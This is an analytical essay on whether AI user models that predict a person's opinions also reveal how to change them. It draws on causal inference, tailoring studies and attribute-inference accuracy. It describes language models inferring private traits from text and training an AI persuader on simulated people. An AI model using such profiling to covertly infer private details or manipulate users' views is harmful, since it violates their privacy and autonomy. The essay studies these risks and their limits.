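# Predicting a person's opinions and knowing how to change them

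## Why predicting an opinion differs from predicting a change of opinion

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can infer a good deal about people from what they write. With enough material on one person, they can also predict many of that person's survey answers. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a voter would rate her support for a carbon tax at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. A campaigner who wants her support now knows her position, but not which argument would raise her rating or by how much. The prediction may or may not help the campaigner work that out.

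If predicting people's opinions and changing them draw on the same knowledge, every improvement in prediction also improves persuasion, and a company with detailed records of its users' opinions can use those records to work out how to change their minds. But if the two draw on different knowledge, a system could become nearly perfect at guessing people's answers and still be of little help in persuading them.

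### User models, simulated respondents and tailoring

A *user model* is whatever a system has inferred or stored about one person and uses to predict that person's answers or behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for the inferences a language model makes about a user during an interaction. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) looks for such inferences about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input.

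Part of a user model comes from *attribute inference*, which means working out unstated facts about a person from text they wrote. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about a nasty intersection and the wait for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns.

A *simulated respondent* is a language model that uses information about a particular real person to answer questions as that person would. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that the information may be an archive of earlier survey answers and interview transcripts, and that researchers often call the result a digital twin. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated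 1,052 US adults from two-hour interviews and surveys. Their best prompted version matched 72.8% of people's answers to a standard opinion survey, while the people themselves repeated 79.5% of their answers two weeks later.

*Tailoring*, which studies often call personalization, is choosing or writing a message to suit what the persuader knows about the recipient. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes it as a central strategy in persuasive technology and says that language models have made it easy. The paper also notes that experiments have had mixed results on whether tailoring helps.

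### Two things to predict

A person's *baseline opinion* is what the person thinks before, or without, any attempt at persuasion. In statistical notation it is Y_i(0), where i stands for the person. Write Y_i(m) for what the same person would think after receiving message m. The *effect of the message* on that person is the difference:

effect of m on i = Y_i(m) − Y_i(0)

The notation comes from the potential outcomes framework, which Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomized experiments. They stress that the two outcomes are separate variables, not two values of one variable. Someone who predicts survey answers is estimating Y_i(0), but a persuader wants the difference between the two outcomes and so also needs Y_i(m) for every message under consideration.

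Medical statisticians make the same distinction. *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials* (2026) defines a patient's digital twin as a model that predicts how the patient would fare under standard care. In a trial where every patient receives the new drug, researchers can estimate the drug's effect by comparing that forecast with what happened, but the forecast alone gives no estimate of the effect before anyone has taken the drug.

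Baseline opinion matters even less when the persuader has to choose between messages. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, points out that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause, and in tailoring the relevant alternative is usually another message. Take a factual message f and a personal story s. The advantage of f over s for person i is

[Y_i(f) − Y_i(0)] − [Y_i(s) − Y_i(0)] = Y_i(f) − Y_i(s)

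and the baseline has dropped out. A persuader who knew Y_i(0) to the decimal would be no closer to a choice, unless people's baselines happened to go together with the quantity on the right.

A simulation can predict a person's opinions accurately and still get the effect of a message wrong, or the reverse. Suppose a message would move someone from 30 to 34. One simulation predicts 20 without the message and 24 with it, so it is 10 points off both times but gets the effect exactly right. Another predicts 32 both times. It is only 2 points off each time, but it predicts no effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) treats simulated responses and simulated effects as "distinct estimation targets" and argues that evidence of accuracy on one does not establish accuracy on the other.

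This difference reflects an older distinction between associational and causal knowledge. Associational knowledge, in Holland's terms, describes how variables go together across a population, such as which answers people with certain attributes tend to give. Causal knowledge describes what would happen if something were different. A user model can predict answers very well using only associational knowledge. It may also contain causal knowledge, but a high score on survey questions doesn't prove that it does.

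### Why nobody observes an effect on one person

A researcher can use a simulated respondent to predict both a person's opinion and the effect of a message on it. To do this, they ask the question once, ask it again of a fresh copy with the message in its prompt, and subtract the first answer from the second. The researcher can check the predicted opinion against the person's real opinion, but can't check the predicted effect this way, because the message's real effect on one person can't be observed.

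Nobody can observe the same unit both with and without a treatment, so nobody can observe the treatment's effect on that unit. Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. One of his examples is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can observe the pupil's test score at the end of the year, but not the score the same pupil would have had after a year of the standard programme.

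A light switch is an apparent exception, since a person can find out what it does by flicking it and watching. Holland gives two conditions that make this reasonable: the room's response does not depend on when the person tries the switch (temporal stability), and an earlier trial does not alter a later one (causal transience). Opinions are unlikely to meet either condition. Asking someone a question on Monday, showing them a message on Tuesday and asking again reveals the message's effect only if the second answer would otherwise have matched the first, and the retest figure from Park and colleagues means that about a fifth of answers changed over two weeks. Testing a second message on the same person is harder still, because they have already read the first. Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023), in *Causal quartets*, raise the same problem with experiments that put each participant through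 both conditions, because the order of the conditions affects the answers.

A randomized experiment gets around the problem by comparing groups instead of estimating each person's effect. Researchers assign, say, 1,000 people by coin flip either to read the message or not. Because chance alone decides who is in each group, each group's average answer is roughly what the other's would have been under the same condition. The difference between the two averages therefore estimates the *average effect*, the mean of Y_i(m) − Y_i(0) over everyone, even though nobody can observe that difference for any one person.

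The average effect can still be a bad guide to any one person. If effects vary a lot from person to person, Holland writes, the average "may be irrelevant" to the person of interest, however carefully researchers estimate it. In a medical example from Gelman and colleagues, a drug raises survival from 30% to 55%. Among 1,000 patients, that could mean that 300 would live either way, 450 would die either way and the drug saves 250. It could also mean that the drug saves 350 and kills 100. The average benefit is 25 percentage points in both cases.

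Persuasion researchers run into this problem with the persuasion rate, which is the share a message wins over among people who would not otherwise have supported a proposal. Wang and colleagues use it as an example of something that even a randomized experiment cannot recover, because it depends on the combination of answers each person would give with and without the message. Suppose 30% of the control group support the proposal and 40% of those who read the message do. If the message drove nobody away, it won over 10 of every 70 non-supporters, or 14%. If it instead drove away all 30 who would have been supporters, it won over 40 of the 70, or 57%. The experiment is consistent with both figures and everything between. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) gives the general bounds and notes that they shrink to the lowest value if one assumes that the message never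 backfires. It describes this assumption as plausible for persuasive messages, but the data cannot confirm it.

### Ana and Ben

Tailoring depends on how the effects of different messages vary from person to person. Lukin, Anand and colleagues hypothesize in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* that emotional arguments resonate with some personalities and factual arguments with others.

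Ana and Ben are both at 30 on the 0 to 100 scale. A persuader can send each of them either a factual message or a personal story.

In world one, the factual message moves Ana 8 points and Ben 0. The story moves Ben 8 points and Ana 0.

In world two, either message moves either person 4 points.

Both messages have the same average effect in both worlds. In world one, the factual message moves Ana 8 points and Ben 0, an average of 4, and the story also averages 4. In world two, each message moves each person 4 points. Sending both people the same message therefore brings their average to 34 in either world, whichever message is sent.

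Suppose the persuader matches messages to people as well as possible. In world one, Ana gets the facts, Ben gets the story, and both end at 38. Ideal tailoring gains 4 points over sending everyone the same message. In world two, both still end at 34, so tailoring gains nothing.

A perfect predictor of baseline opinions returns 30 for Ana and 30 for Ben in both worlds. Longer interviews or a better model would not help, because the predictions already have no error. The persuader could not tell from them whether tailoring was worthwhile or, in world one, who should get which message. If the persuader swapped the messages in world one, both people would stay at 30, a worse result than not tailoring.

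An experiment on a large population of half Anas and half Bens would show how each group responds to a message only if the researchers estimated more than the message's average effect. They could split participants by a trait that separates the Anas from the Bens and estimate the effect within each group, which statisticians call a conditional average effect. They would need to have measured the right trait and recruited many people. Gelman and colleagues note that, under some reasonable assumptions, estimating an interaction, such as the difference in effect between two groups, takes 16 times the sample needed for a main effect.

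Another approach is to repeat treatments on the same person. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* describes medical trials that compare two treatments within a single patient. A set of these trials can establish whether patients differ in their response to treatment, which is otherwise mixed up with other variation. *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* (2012) applies the idea to marketing, using repeated exposures to several influence strategies to estimate each strategy's effect on each participant. These designs need assumptions like those in the light-switch example, but they do produce evidence about how individuals respond.

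### Position, persuadability and fit

People can also differ in how they respond to messages without giving a persuader any reason to tailor them. Suppose Ana is easy to move and gains 8 points from either message, while Ben gains nothing from either. Each message again averages 4 points, and the scores afterwards look the same as in world one, with half the recipients of each message at 38 and half still at 30. But switching messages would not help Ben. Or suppose the story is more persuasive for both of them, moving each by 6 points while the facts move each by 2. The persuader should then send everyone the story.

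| Pattern of effects | Facts: Ana / Ben | Story: Ana / Ben | Average gain, best single message | Average gain, best matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World one | 8 / 0 | 0 / 8 | 4 | 8 |
| World two | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ana easy to move, Ben not | 8 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Story stronger for everyone | 2 / 2 | 6 / 6 | 6 | 6 |

Each effect in the table is the sum of four parts: the overall average, an amount for how persuadable the person is, an amount for how strong the message is in general, and a remainder. The remainder is the *person-by-message difference*, the part of the effect that depends on pairing this person with this message. For Ana and the factual message in world one, the sum is 4 + 0 + 0 + 4. When Ana is easy to move, it is 4 + 4 + 0 + 0. The total is 8 points in both cases, but only the effect in world one depends on her getting the right message.

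Psychologists made this distinction long before language models. In *An Overview of Persuasibility Research*, Janis and Hovland (1959) separated a person's general susceptibility to influence, which they called unbound, from susceptibilities bound to a particular topic, appeal, argument or style. They imagined a set of regression equations, one for each class of message, that would use a person's traits to predict how much their opinion would change. An unbound trait would have a sizable weight in every equation, while a bound trait would have a large weight in some and no weight in others. If all the important traits were unbound, the ranking of people by how easily they are persuaded would be much the same for every message, and there would be no basis for tailoring messages to different people.

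A persuader might know where a person stands, how persuadable the person is, or which message suits the person, without knowing the other two. Tailoring a message helps only when the persuader knows which message suits the person.

Knowing where someone stands also helps show how far they could move, since a person already at 95 has little room to move up. Baseline predictions can even help identify the people whom an intervention would change. *Causal Classification* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2022) compares this task with ordinary outcome prediction and reports that, in one real online advertising application, models that only predicted outcomes identified these people very well. That result concerns whom to treat, not which message to send, but it shows how baseline knowledge can substitute for causal knowledge when the two are correlated. The same could hold for messages. Ana and Ben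 give the same answer about the carbon tax, but they might differ in a dozen other answers that a good user model also predicts, and one of those might correlate with a preference for facts over stories. The persuader could not learn of that correlation from baseline answers alone.

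## Three views of what a predictive model of a person is worth to a persuader

To find out whether Ana would respond better to facts or to a story, a persuader needs evidence beyond her baseline answers. Researchers disagree about where that evidence can come from and how useful it would be. Some think a good enough predictor already supplies it, because a model that can answer as Ana would can also answer as she would after reading the message. Others treat knowledge of what changes people's minds as separate from prediction, and think persuaders acquire it by trying to persuade people. A third group thinks knowing Ana better would help a persuader little, because something else limits persuasion. Few people hold any of these views without qualification, and some have given arguments for two of them.

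### A good enough predictor shows what would move someone

A table of Ana's survey answers covers only the questions she answered. A simulated respondent is more like a function that takes any message m, including one nobody has ever sent, and returns a guess at Y_i(m), her opinion after receiving it. A persuader could draft a hundred appeals for the carbon tax, test each on the simulated Ana and send the real Ana the one that produced the highest rating.

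Park and colleagues list piloting interventions among the uses of such simulations. In 2025, Binz and colleagues made the much bolder claim that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, can "predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment expressible in language". *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) quotes this claim and notes that it has drawn pointed criticism on methodological grounds. If the claim is right, though, these models can also predict how a person will answer a question after receiving a message, since that is an experiment expressible in language.

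*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) applies the idea by training a language model to persuade a simulated person, in 120 scenarios across five domains. After each turn, the method estimates the simulated person's beliefs from the scores the underlying model gives to possible answers, and rewards the persuader for the change in those beliefs. This training can run through far more conversations than any experiment with people. But the persuader learns what changes the simulated person's beliefs, which helps with real people only if the simulation responds as they do.

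One possible reason is that language models learn by predicting text that includes many examples of people changing their minds or refusing to, such as forum threads where someone concedes a point, memoirs of leaving a church, and write-ups of persuasion experiments. To predict the next comment in an argument well, a model has to use the previous comment as well as any clues about the writer, so this training is much closer to predicting Y_i(m) than training on survey answers would be.

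*Automated Social Science* (2024) argues that language models hold latent information about human behaviour, which researchers can extract by running simulated experiments. When the researchers instead described the experiments to a model and asked it to forecast the effects, its forecasts were on average 13.2 times larger than the simulated effects. So a persuader may do better to question the simulated Ana with and without the message than to ask a model how far the message would move her. But the study compared the forecasts with simulations, so it can't show which is closer to how real people would behave.

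*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) partly answers the standard objection that a system trained only on recorded data learns correlations but not causes. The researchers trained an agent to imitate recordings of an expert working with five linked variables. The expert first changed each variable to see what happened, then used the results to push a chosen variable as high as possible. Variable D never influenced variable E in the recordings, but it strongly influenced E in the systems used to test the agent. The agent discovered the link through its own experiments and came close to the best possible score. A language model trained only to predict text could also extend experimental strategies to new cases when given a few worked examples with explanations.

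A model can therefore learn from recorded data how to find causes, but the agent still had to run experiments when it encountered a new system. A chatbot talking with Ana can experiment by trying one argument, reading her reply and trying another. A model that only fills in her survey answers can't test arguments on her.

### Richens and Everitt's theorem

The training-text argument makes it plausible that a good predictor has causal knowledge, and a theorem appears to show that it must. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

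Suppose a survey of 100 people finds that 40 trust climate scientists and support a carbon tax, 40 do neither, 10 only trust the scientists and 10 only support the tax. Someone who predicts support from trust will be right about 80 of them, whether trusting scientists leads people to support the tax or supporting the tax leads people to trust the scientists who recommend it. Now suppose a campaign gets all 100 people to trust the scientists. The number of supporters will rise from 50 to 80 if trust drives support, but stay at 50 if support drives trust. To predict support reliably after the campaign, a forecaster must know which way the influence runs, and the original survey doesn't show that.

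Richens and Everitt make this general. They describe an environment as a causal network, which records which variables directly influence which others, and how probable each value of a variable is given its direct causes. An agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a utility, or score. For a forecaster the decision is the prediction, and the score falls as the error grows. An intervention σ then changes the environment, for instance by fixing a variable at some value or shifting it by a constant. The theorem uses *local* interventions, which alter a variable without reference to the values of the others, and mixtures that apply several of these with set probabilities. The agent learns which intervention has happened and chooses a policy for the new situation. Its regret is the expected score it gives up compared with the best available policy, and the theorem assumes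 a limit δ on it:

expected score of best policy under σ − expected score of agent's policy under σ ≤ δ, for every σ

If δ is zero for all mixtures of local interventions, the agent's policies determine the entire causal network among the variables that influence the score. If δ is small but above zero, they determine an approximate network, which may lack some weak causal links and whose probabilities have errors that grow in proportion to δ. The proof works by varying the mixtures until the agent switches from one decision to another. The two decisions must be equally good at the switching point, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities, and enough of these equations determine the network. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model can achieve low regret.

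A model that predicts survey answers meets most of the theorem's conditions. One condition is that the decision must not affect the environment variables that determine the score, which Richens and Everitt call an *unmediated* task. Predicting Ana's answer meets this condition because it doesn't change her answer, but persuasion fails it because the message is meant to change Ana. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to tasks of that kind but do not prove it. This gap matters little to someone who thinks prediction is enough, because the theorem could still cover a model that forecasts Ana's response to each message, and the persuader could use the forecasts.

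The theorem also requires that the best decision depend on how the environment's variables are distributed. Predicting opinions meets this condition, because the best prediction depends on what people think. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as a variable that changes the spread of an outcome but never its average, and there is no particular reason to think that opinions are such a case.

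Survey prediction doesn't meet the theorem's condition that a model perform well across a range of interventions. In the usual test, researchers hold back some of a person's answers and check whether the model can fill them in, without intervening on anything. Testing the model on many new questions doesn't test it under many conditions, because a new question changes what counts as a correct prediction and leaves the people as they were. Richens and Everitt call changes to the scoring "task shifts", and their theorem requires good performance under "domain shifts", which are changes to the environment itself. They show that the best policies for domain shifts contain enough information to work out the best policies for task shifts, but they don't show the reverse. A model could therefore answer every question on a survey correctly for every respondent without meeting the theorem's condition.

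But they also cite the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, according to which observational data alone is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

Comparing a simulated respondent's answers with and without a message may not isolate the message's effect, because the message can also change what the model infers about the respondent. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked a small OpenAI model to play a grocery shopper and varied the price of 40 products. Raising a product's stated price also raised the prices the model gave for the shopper's last purchase and for competing products. In a real experiment, those prices would not change. The model had correctly learned that high prices tend to occur together, and it filled in the other prices to match. The same could happen with persuasion. Telling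 a model that Ana has just read a story about a flooded town may change its estimate of where she lives or what she usually reads.

A richer user model leaves less for the language model to fill in, which is a point in favour of the prediction view. Adding demographic details improved Gui and Toubia's simulations but didn't remove the problem, and they warn that facts stated in a prompt can weigh more heavily in a simulated decision than in a real one. They prefer to tell the model about the experimental design, which helped with every model they tested.

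So the theorem supports a conditional version of the view. A forecaster that stayed accurate across a very wide range of interventions on people's beliefs and circumstances, including messages, would have to contain causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt expect success across a narrower range to imply some causal knowledge too, but less. Even the complete network would give conditional average effects, not the effect on Ana alone. A larger problem is that accuracy across interventions is a much stronger requirement than accuracy about survey answers, and the only way to check it is to see how real people respond. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a forecaster, because an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined.

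### Thin user models

Experiments on tailoring have had mixed results, which seems to count against the view that prediction is enough. The usual reply is that the user models were poor. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who study personalized persuasion, defend this position most clearly. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* describes an "identification-customization" challenge, in which a persuader has to find out what matters to someone and then write something to suit. Both steps used to be slow and expensive, and generative AI helps with them.

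Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article about their work, gives Teeny's example of a science-fiction fan who sees an advertisement for a fantasy film because the advertiser considers the genres similar. Some science-fiction fans can't stand dragons and elves, and an advertiser who knew this fan was one of them would not waste the advertisement. The article suggests that demographic facts are even broader, and that more precise information about values and preferences should make tailoring more effective. It also notes that most research has matched messages to one personality trait at a time, whereas an AI system could use many at once.

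The dispute became explicit in 2024. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 facts about individual people and found no overall advantage from tailored messages. Teeny and Matz replied that this was "expected", because the trial used ten "simple sociodemographics" rather than "rich psychological characteristics". Hackenburg and Margetts call this argument puzzling in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They say decades of political science show that party, race, age and gender play a large part in people's attitudes, votes and receptivity to messages, and that these are the facts campaigns actually have.

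Only the part about receptivity answers Teeny and Matz, since the rest is about predicting baseline opinions and votes. Hackenburg and Margetts accept that tailoring may need richer data than many people expected, and they had already suggested that their findings might be a lower bound.

Later work has used more detailed user models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) trained models partly on conversations that came with the participant's initial attitude, their reasons in their own words and nine other facts, including ideology, confidence in the attitude and how important the issue was to them. This information goes well beyond demographics, though it is still much less detailed than the two-hour interviews that Park and colleagues used, whose transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.

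*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) instead builds profiles from a person's past writing. It criticizes earlier persuasion research for relying largely on predefined attributes, and some other profiling methods for capturing a person's style and topics better than their values. It aims to predict whether a message will persuade the person, rather than how they would answer a survey.

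### What moves people is separate knowledge

Someone can predict behaviour well without any idea of what produces it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) develops this point for *theory of mind*, the ability to understand what others do in terms of their beliefs, desires and other mental states. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she isn't looking, and a child is asked where she will look for it. The child may say "the basket" because they understand that Sally has a false belief that will guide her search, or only because they have noticed that people look for things where they last saw them.

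Moore and colleagues call the second child's ability *associative theory of mind*, which maps cues about someone's mental state to what that person is likely to do. *Causal theory of mind* means understanding mental states as causes of behaviour. They add *planning theory of mind*, which means using that causal understanding in an interaction to work out how to change what someone thinks or does.

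Their example of planning is persuading someone to adopt a vegan diet. It helps to know whether the person values animal welfare, worries about the environment or spends a lot of time cooking, and a persuader can find this out by asking. Suppose an associative user model has learned that people who post photographs of rescue dogs tend to be sympathetic to veganism. It may perfectly predict how a user named Ana would answer a question about veganism. A causal user model might represent that Ana cares about animals, believes that dairy cows live comfortably and drinks milk because of that belief. The two models would predict the same answers from Ana today, and their predictions would differ only after somebody told her something new about dairy farms.

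A system can identify someone's mental states and still link them to persuasive strategies only by association. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) describes a persuader that infers a person's intention, desire and belief from the conversation before it picks a strategy. A turn counts as a success if the person's desire moves towards the persuader's goal. If the system has learned only which strategies usually appear in conversations with people who want a given thing, it can predict which strategy a persuader would use, but not whether that strategy would work.

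On this view, people learn what persuades others by trying. Moore and colleagues allow that adults may mostly persuade by association, but suggest that the ability to pick up the right associations may depend on having been able to intervene earlier in life and see the results. An experienced salesperson has made the same pitch to thousands of customers and watched them react. A company whose chatbot holds millions of conversations could learn in much the same way, and far faster.

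The necessary records would contain a person, a message and the person's later opinion, preferably with messages assigned at random. Otherwise, the persuader's choice of who gets which message can bias the results. If campaigners send statistics mainly to engineers and stories mainly to everyone else, and engineers are easier to persuade, statistics will look more persuasive than stories even if they aren't. Li and Ji's distinction between simulated responses and simulated effects is the statistical counterpart of this view.

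A language model might still have acquired this separate knowledge of how to change opinions without anyone running an experiment, because its training text contains millions of attempts at persuasion along with the replies. But this record is skewed. People choose which arguments to read, those who announce a change of mind in public may be unusual, and silent readers leave no evidence of their reactions. Lampinen and colleagues cite a harsher judgement by Willig and colleagues, who say that language models only "recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data". Recited knowledge could still be useful to a persuader. If enough people have written that graphs didn't move them but meeting someone affected did, a model can repeat that lesson. It is less clear that it could infer whether the lesson applies to Ana.

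It is also hard to tell from a system's behaviour which kind of knowledge it has. Moore and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 in a persuasion game and interpreted its behaviour as associative, but they acknowledge that weak planning or poor tracking of information could produce the same pattern.

They also suggest that real-world persuasion "may not call for much" planning theory of mind, since persuaders can fall back on rehearsed, general-purpose arguments. Someone could accept all their claims about causal knowledge and still conclude that persuaders don't need much of it.

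### Knowledge of the person is not the limit

Hackenburg and Margetts drew a similar conclusion from their trial, writing that the influence of current language models may come from the persuasiveness of their "generic, nontargeted messages" rather than their ability to tailor. Given what they said to Teeny and Matz, they were judging the models of 2024, not predicting that tailoring would never work. The more general position requires both that people respond to much the same arguments and that the main obstacles to persuasion lie elsewhere.

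*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* gives background to the first claim, explaining that tailoring assumes different groups respond differently to the same input. Earlier research has disputed this assumption, but according to the paper, most scholars accept that tailoring works.

Differences in how far people move are consistent with the first claim, and they can arise from baseline opinion alone. In a simple model, people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, so an argument multiplies the odds they give to a claim. Ben thinks there is a 50% chance that a carbon tax would cut emissions, and Ana puts it at 5%. An argument that triples the odds takes Ben to 75% and Ana to about 14%. One that doubles them takes Ben to 67% and Ana to about 10%. Ben moves much further than Ana either way, but the first argument works better on both.

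Tailoring would help if the same argument multiplied Ana's and Ben's odds by different amounts, perhaps because Ana trusts economists and Ben doesn't. Someone who doubts the value of tailoring can accept that such differences exist and still think they are small compared with the difference between a strong argument and a weak one.

If so, having good reasons matters more than choosing among them. Knowing that Ana's main objection is the cost to rural drivers is useful only if there is a good answer to it. A good answer may convince most people with a similar worry, and a persuader could include it in the message to everyone. In a conversation, the persuader hardly needs a user model to find the objection, because Ana will probably raise it herself.

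Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks other obstacles matter more. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that chatbots can change people's minds and calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still.

Some invented figures show how readership could matter more than tailoring. Suppose the best general message moves its readers by 4 points and a perfectly tailored one by 5, but only one recipient in fifty reads either. Averaged over all recipients, the general message gains 0.08 points and the tailored one 0.10. Perfect knowledge of every recipient therefore adds 0.02 points, while doubling the readership of the general message would add 0.08.

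Attention is a weaker objection than it looks, though. In the example, the tailored message is still 25% better than the general one however many people read it, and tailoring might attract more readers. Attention also matters less for an assistant that people already use every day. Teeny remarks in the Kellogg Insight article that people often write to chatbots as if to a confidant, which gives the operator both their attention and a detailed user model. A skeptic of tailoring by such an assistant has to argue that people respond to much the same arguments, or that their existing beliefs are too strong for tailoring to make much difference.

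Moore and colleagues suggest that even that claim might fail for people who weigh the content of a message carefully. Psychologists distinguish these people from those who go by surface cues, such as how confident the message sounds. Moore and colleagues think an argument built around someone's own beliefs should have more of an advantage with the careful ones. Most people take in most messages with little effort, so tailoring could look useless on average and still matter for a reflective person deciding something important.

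### What should happen as user models improve

Suppose researchers write a fixed set of messages about the carbon tax. They measure how much further people's opinions move, on average, when a system uses a model of each person to choose a message than when everyone gets the single best message. Then they improve the models and measure again. They could add longer interviews and more survey answers, which would make predictions of baseline opinions more accurate, or they could add records of how people responded to earlier messages.

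| View | Gain from tailoring with better baseline prediction only | Gain from tailoring after adding data on responses to messages |
|---|---|---|
| A good enough predictor shows what would move someone | Grows | Grows as far as predictions improve further |
| What moves people is separate knowledge | Stays about the same | Grows |
| Knowledge of the person is not the limit | Stays small | Stays small |

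Studies that improve only the baseline predictions can't alone decide among the three views. If the gain stays small, that counts against the view that prediction is enough, but both of the other views would lead us to expect it, and only response data can separate them. Results from a commercial platform would also be hard to interpret, because the company's records of what Ana thinks and of how she reacted to past messages tend to grow together, so a rising gain could come from either.

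The prediction view also risks becoming impossible to refute, since its defenders can explain away every disappointing result by saying that the user model had too little detail. They could avoid this by stating in advance how accurate the model must be. A natural threshold is retest agreement. Once a user model predicts Ana's answers on the relevant questions about as well as she repeats them herself, a lack of detail no longer explains much, and any gain from better baseline prediction should already have appeared.

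## How accurately models predict what one person thinks

Some user models now come fairly close to retest agreement (how often people give the same answer when asked again), while others fall far short. Most of the difference comes from what information the system has about the person and what it has to predict. Language models are good at inferring plain facts from someone's writing. Opinions are harder to predict, and published estimates of how much harder vary widely, partly because researchers score predictions in different ways.

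### Inferring facts from someone's writing

The "hook turn" example comes from a study of 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments, all written between 2012 and early 2016. Staab and colleagues read the profiles and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes, including age, sex, income and place of birth. Then they gave the comments to nine language models. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses did 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%).

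The labels record what a careful human reader concluded, so a model that makes the same mistake as the reader is still marked correct. The test also leaves out anything the readers couldn't infer. They were at least "quite certain" of 1,066 labels, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for 520 people with eight attributes each. The 85% therefore applies to facts that people had more or less revealed.

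Later, in *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 208 Reddit users who had given their age or sex in the tags beside their names. They removed comments that stated these facts outright. With a user's whole comment history in a single prompt, the model was right 92.1% of the time, but this approach failed for seven users whose histories were too long. The scoring was lenient, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the person's age.

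On synthetic profiles with eight attributes, the same approach scored 88.7%. But *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.6% for GPT-4o on profiles from the same collection, and 67.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model. The 18-point gap for one model on one collection probably comes from which labels the researchers kept and how strictly they marked the answers, so any single accuracy figure for attribute inference needs similar caution.

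People also reveal a lot in conversations with chatbots. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that one conversation exposed an average of about 8.5 of 21 attributes when a model had three tries at guessing each, and about 6.9 on the first try. The attributes included counselling history and current distress.

### From facts to opinions

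Ana's age, city and job are little help in predicting her view of a carbon tax. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only people's demographic attributes, its predictions matched 60.4% of their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey on politics, religion, family and trust in institutions. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone matched 59.3%.

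Demographics add so little because they change how likely each answer is, but usually not which answer is most likely. Suppose 60% of Americans support a carbon tax, including 70% of those under 35 and 52% of those over 65. The best guess is "supports" for someone in either age group, and for someone whose age is unknown. The difference between 70% and 52% matters to pollsters, but it doesn't help predict one person's answer.

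Party is more informative than age, and models can often infer it from posts that have nothing to do with politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to classify about 2,000 Reddit users as Republicans or Democrats. Using only posts on general topics, it reached an F1 score of 0.80, where random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect classification 1. On the debating site Debate.org, where users had stated their party, it reached 0.69. Posts there about religion were nearly as informative as posts about politics, while posts about sport and music were less so. The Reddit users were probably easier to classify than lukewarm partisans would be, because the researchers had chosen people whose comments consistently won approval in a Republican or Democratic forum.

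Even when given a person's correct party, language models tend to predict opinions that follow party lines more closely than real people's opinions do. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents. Party explained between 2.5 and 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. The highest figure came from GPT-6.1 Sol, the only frontier closed model in the study. Simulated opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were also far more strongly correlated than they are in real people. The paper relates this to political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 argument that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue. If Ana is a Democrat with doubts about carbon taxes,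 a simulation based on her party will probably miss those doubts.

Models may not be able to make use of a person's own words, even though those words might convey more than a list of attributes. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people would. The posts did not consistently make the models' answers more accurate, and longer extracts did not reliably reduce the errors. The study used models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and it tested personality rather than opinions. Still, posts like these are the kind of material an advertiser or campaign can collect.

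### Interviews and surveys

Models predict most accurately for people who have spent hours describing themselves. Park and colleagues tested their simulations on 150 General Social Survey questions. They withheld each person's answer to the question being predicted and removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview or with other survey questions.

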